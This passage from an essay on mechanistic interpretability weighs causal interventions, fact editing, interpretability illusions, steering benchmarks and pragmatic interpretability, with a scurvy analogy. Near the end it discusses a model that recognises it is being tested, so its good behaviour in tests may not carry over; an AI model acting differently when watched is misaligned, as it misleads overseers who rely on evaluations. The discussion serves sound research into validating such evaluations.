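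Copying variables was the best method on 8 of the 10 kinds of unfamiliar question, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. But on familiar questions about prices, the probe scored higher than copying variables, at 0.955 against 0.907. If Huang and colleagues had tested only familiar questions, they would have seen little reason to care about the algorithm.

The second row concerns the same name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. Their non-linear translation failed on unfamiliar names, while Huang and colleagues' linear one still worked for names in another language. The models and measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that testing on new inputs can distinguish a real match from one the translation created.

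Tests of prediction can also distinguish between variables that swaps can't. Huang and colleagues found that variables that passed more swaps were usually better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but this pattern didn't hold among variables that passed nearly all of them. Some activity in early layers passed almost every swap and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes that activity easily even when it goes on to answer wrongly.

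Prediction also has limits as a criterion. Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be, and they assume that right answers come from the algorithm they know. If a model reached the right answer by another method, they would expect it to make a mistake. Two algorithms can also agree on every new input anyone tries, in which case prediction can't distinguish them. The method worked less well where researchers know less about the algorithm. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was hardly better than the model's own confidence in some cases.

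### Choosing the better explanation

If several algorithms survive all these tests, a researcher could choose the one that is the best explanation in other respects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations of neural networks by the virtues that philosophers of science look for in theories. These include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to unify many facts, and what the physicist David Deutsch calls being "hard to vary", meaning that changing any detail would spoil the explanation.

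She should apply these virtues to an algorithm and its translation together, because the rescued rival's algorithm is exactly as simple as the correct circuit's. Each makes two comparisons and compares the results. But the correct circuit's translation just pairs h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, while the rival's needs a table of 240 activities. Most of that table is easy to vary, because any activity that produces the right answer would work.

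Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation even for their tiny networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron. The virtues can also conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

A deeper worry is that a simple explanation may be more pleasant without being more likely to be true. Geiger, Harding and Icard partly answer this by pointing out that networks that generalise well seem to learn compact solutions. Some evidence also suggests that networks begin to generalise when such a solution replaces what they had memorised. If so, the simpler algorithm is probably the correct explanation of a network that does well on new inputs, but the long table may be the correct explanation of one that has only memorised its 16 training examples.

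## When interventions succeed without a correct explanation

People can control something reliably while believing a false explanation of it. From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice to its sailors, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many doctors thought that the acid in the juice was the cure. When the navy switched to West Indian limes in the 1860s, their theory gave them no reason to worry, because limes are at least as acidic as lemons. But the cure is vitamin C, and limes contain less of it. Few people noticed that lime juice was less effective, because steamships had made voyages so short. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues tested both juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice hardly worked at all.

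A naval surgeon in 1800 could correctly predict what would happen to a crew that got no lemon juice, but not what would happen if it got vinegar instead. For an interventionist, understanding comes in degrees, depending on how many such questions someone can answer. The surgeon understood scurvy better than someone who knew only that sailors tended to recover on land, but much less well than a chemist who knows about vitamin C and can predict that boiling the juice will weaken it. On a factive view, he knew that lemon juice prevents scurvy but didn't understand why. On either view, his success with lemons didn't favour the theory that acid prevents scurvy over theories that attribute the effect to something else in lemons, because they all predict the same success.

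### Changing a fact in the wrong place

Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to find where a language model stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and ROME, methods for locating and changing a fact, respectively. They used tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide for that choice, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

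Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In causal tracing, researchers add random noise to the model's input for "Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.001. They then rerun the noisy prompt with the original activity restored in a few layers. If the probability recovers to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5, because half of the lost probability has returned.

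ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a false answer chosen in advance. If p is the probability of the false answer, the score for an edit is:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between edit scores and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

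Edits at layer 6 scored 99 per cent on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may still show where the model carries a fact, but that need not be the best place to change it.

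*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a more extreme case. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, choosing those whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch made the same kind of adjustment at random heads and often saw no effect, which seems to show that the chosen heads are special.

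They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, instead of calculating it from the heads' average activity. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly picked heads matched fine-tuning, and none of those 5 distinguished true answers from false ones well. A trained edit can add information that the heads never carried, much as the translations in Sutter and colleagues' theorem contained the answers. Its success shows that the rest of the network responds to these heads, but not that the network normally uses them to produce true answers.

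### A layer with two units

An edit can even work through a route that the network never uses, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A small network adapted from one of theirs has an input x and a layer with two units, p and q:

p = x

q = 0

output = x + 2q

The output always equals the input, which reaches it without passing through the layer. Nothing reads p. Changing q would affect the output, but q is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 while copying parts of the layer from a run on 5:

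| What she copies | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum, p + q | 3 | 2 | 5 |

To copy the sum, she raises p + q from 1 to 5 and keeps p − q at 1, so each unit goes up by 2. The output becomes 5, as it would if the network stored its input in the sum. But the sum follows the input only because of p and affects the output only because of q. Copying it pushes q to a value that q never takes without the intervention.

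Distributed alignment search can find combinations like p + q, because it trains them to produce a chosen effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model prefer "John". Copying this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7 per cent, but copying the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream reversed the preference, and still did so after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads don't read.

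This may also explain why ROME's edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found interventions of the same kind that closely approximate many of these edits, and the interventions stopped working without the part that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. Their argument is easy to apply to the two-unit layer. Normally p + q and p − q both equal x, and we can rewrite the output as:

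output = x + (p + q) − (p − q)

On this description, the layer carries two copies of the input that cancel out, and the researcher changed one of them. Wu and colleagues think this is a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the unread part rejects good directions. In Makelov and colleagues' original example, the layer has a third unit, which carries the input to the output. Copying that unit is obviously the right intervention, but Wu and colleagues calculate that it keeps only 20 per cent of its effect in the test. That figure depends on scale, because the intervention keeps its whole effect if we stretch the remaining part of the direction back to its full length, as Makelov and colleagues do. The misleading direction then keeps its whole effect too, so the test can't tell the two apart in that network.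 The test does work in the two-unit layer, where the real route lies outside the layer. There, removing the unread part of p + q leaves only q, and copying q changes nothing.

Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that did change a model's answers, for example about which city a landmark is in. Without the unread part, these directions also stopped changing the answers.

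Both sides can agree about what happens when someone raises p + q to 5, but they disagree about whether it shows how the network normally gets its answers. Makelov and colleagues have the better case. They found a direction in GPT-2 with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. The search's success is therefore little evidence of what the network learned, as with Sutter and colleagues' untrained models.

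### Effects larger than the network's own

Copying p + q raises the output by 4, copying p − q lowers it by 4, and copying the whole layer leaves it unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up like this in general, at least approximately when the changes are small. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the layer changes the output in the opposite direction.

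In one small model given film reviews, a direction trained to make it answer "terrible" moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of swapping the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The excess had therefore come mainly from the training, although researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that they isolated a feature more cleanly.

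Interventions can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside almost any shape those states fill, and measure similar departures with three common methods.

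They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't reveal. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. One that leaves the output unchanged may be harmless to a claim about the output but still mislead someone about the layers in between.

Researchers can't easily tell which successful interventions on an ordinary network worked through a hidden route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. They trained distributed alignment search on models with planted routes, using a task about choosing between "he" and "she". For three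 of the four kinds of route, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successful interventions depended mainly on the planted routes.

Measuring how far an intervention moved the layer from its natural states did not identify these cases. On this task, the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others. Restricting later neurons to their usual range of activity and checking whether the new answer persisted worked better, but this test was unreliable when the intervention acted through an unusual combination of activities that were each within the usual range.

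In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen intervened at the last word and kept the search away from the directions that carry the real signal. Hidden routes seem uncommon in ordinary experiments on the models they tested, although their check could miss routes made of unusual combinations.

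### Steering compared with asking

If a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, increasing its activity should make a model write about the bridge. Researchers call this steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, using 500 topics for each layer tested. Another model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the topic, following the user's instruction and being fluent. If the ratings are a, b and c, the overall score is:

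3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A separate test measured how well each method detects a topic in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: tell the model to include the topic | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
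| Difference between average activity with and without the topic | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects the topic | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe: train one direction only to detect | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe detected topics almost as well as any other method but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features that detected topics better didn't improve steering either. So a researcher who has found a direction that reliably indicates a topic still doesn't know whether the network uses it.

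Prompting outperformed feature steering, but someone who asks a model to mention baseball learns nothing about how the model does it. The request also draws on everything the model has learned about following instructions, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say that the comparison can seem unfair. A feature's poorer performance is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in the network. It is stronger evidence against the feature's label. If increasing a feature labelled "baseball" doesn't produce baseball, the label is probably wrong or incomplete. AxBench attributes the low scores partly to automatically generated labels.

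Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling features differently, matching them to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches, after discarding features that seemed to have little influence on the output. Their result therefore shows that some features can be used to control the output, but doesn't establish that a typical feature can.

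Even if a method steered a model better than its rivals, that wouldn't show that it explains the model. ReFT-r1 steers fairly well because training adjusts its direction to make the model write the desired text. Wang and Veitch similarly trained edits that worked at random attention heads.

### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers to work directly on problems that matter for safe AI and to measure progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and designing new ones only when those fail. It supports curiosity-driven work if researchers set a time limit and validate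 the results on a proxy task.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet notices that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

There is a strong case for this position. People easily mistake a satisfying story for understanding, and measuring performance on a task can expose the mistake. For example, a feature's label may look convincing until someone tries to steer the model with that feature. An explanation that improves no prediction or decision is also hard to distinguish from a wrong one. Waiting for a full explanation also delays useful interventions. The Royal Navy was right to issue lemon juice in 1795, more than a century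 before anyone identified vitamin C.

The limes show what can go wrong. A score covers only the situations in which someone measured it. Suppose engineers steer a model so that it stops mentioning that it is being tested, and it behaves well. They may have removed its ability to recognise a test, or only its tendency to mention one. The score is the same either way. But if the model still recognises tests, its good behaviour during them is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. To tell which change they have made, the engineers need to know something about the mechanism.

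*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream measure. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. This is a good reason to fund some research with no obvious use, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular explanation is right.

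Proxy tasks can partly answer the objection if they include unfamiliar situations, as Huang and colleagues' tests did. Knowing the algorithm brought a measurable benefit in those tests, which a pragmatist can accept as evidence. But tests can't cover every situation, and a correct account of the mechanism is most valuable in situations that nobody thought to test.

### When success is good evidence

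How much a successful intervention supports an explanation depends on how likely the success would have been if the explanation were false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of success if true ÷ chance of success if false)

Suppose a researcher thinks that one particular attention head controls truthfulness, and a trained edit to that head works. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, such edits worked on 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads. So even if an edit to the right head were certain to work, her success would multiply the odds that she has found it by only 4.8. If she had started by treating all 1,024 heads as equally likely, the probability would rise from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

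She also has to choose the head beforehand. If each wrong head has a 5 in 24 chance of working, someone who tries ten has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

A specific prediction is less likely to come true by accident. If someone edits a model to place Paris in Italy, the model should still place Marseille in France, and it should give the new answer when the user rephrases the question. Hase and colleagues scored edits on both criteria. Side effects matter for steering too. In AxBench, stronger steering made models follow instructions less well, regardless of the steering method.

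The size of the effect should also vary with the size of the intervention as the explanation implies. An effect three times too large is a failed prediction, even if it goes in the right direction. But a graded effect isn't enough to show that the explanation is correct. In the two-unit layer, copying p + q from a run on 3 gives an output of 3, and copying it from a run on 5 gives 5. The researcher discovers her mistake only when she copies both units and the output doesn't change.

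The most useful interventions are those where rival explanations predict different results. James Lind ran one in 1747, when he gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different treatments, including oranges and lemons, vinegar, and dilute sulphuric acid. The two who ate the fruit recovered quickly. If acid had been the cure, the sailors who took vinegar or sulphuric acid should have recovered too, but they didn't.
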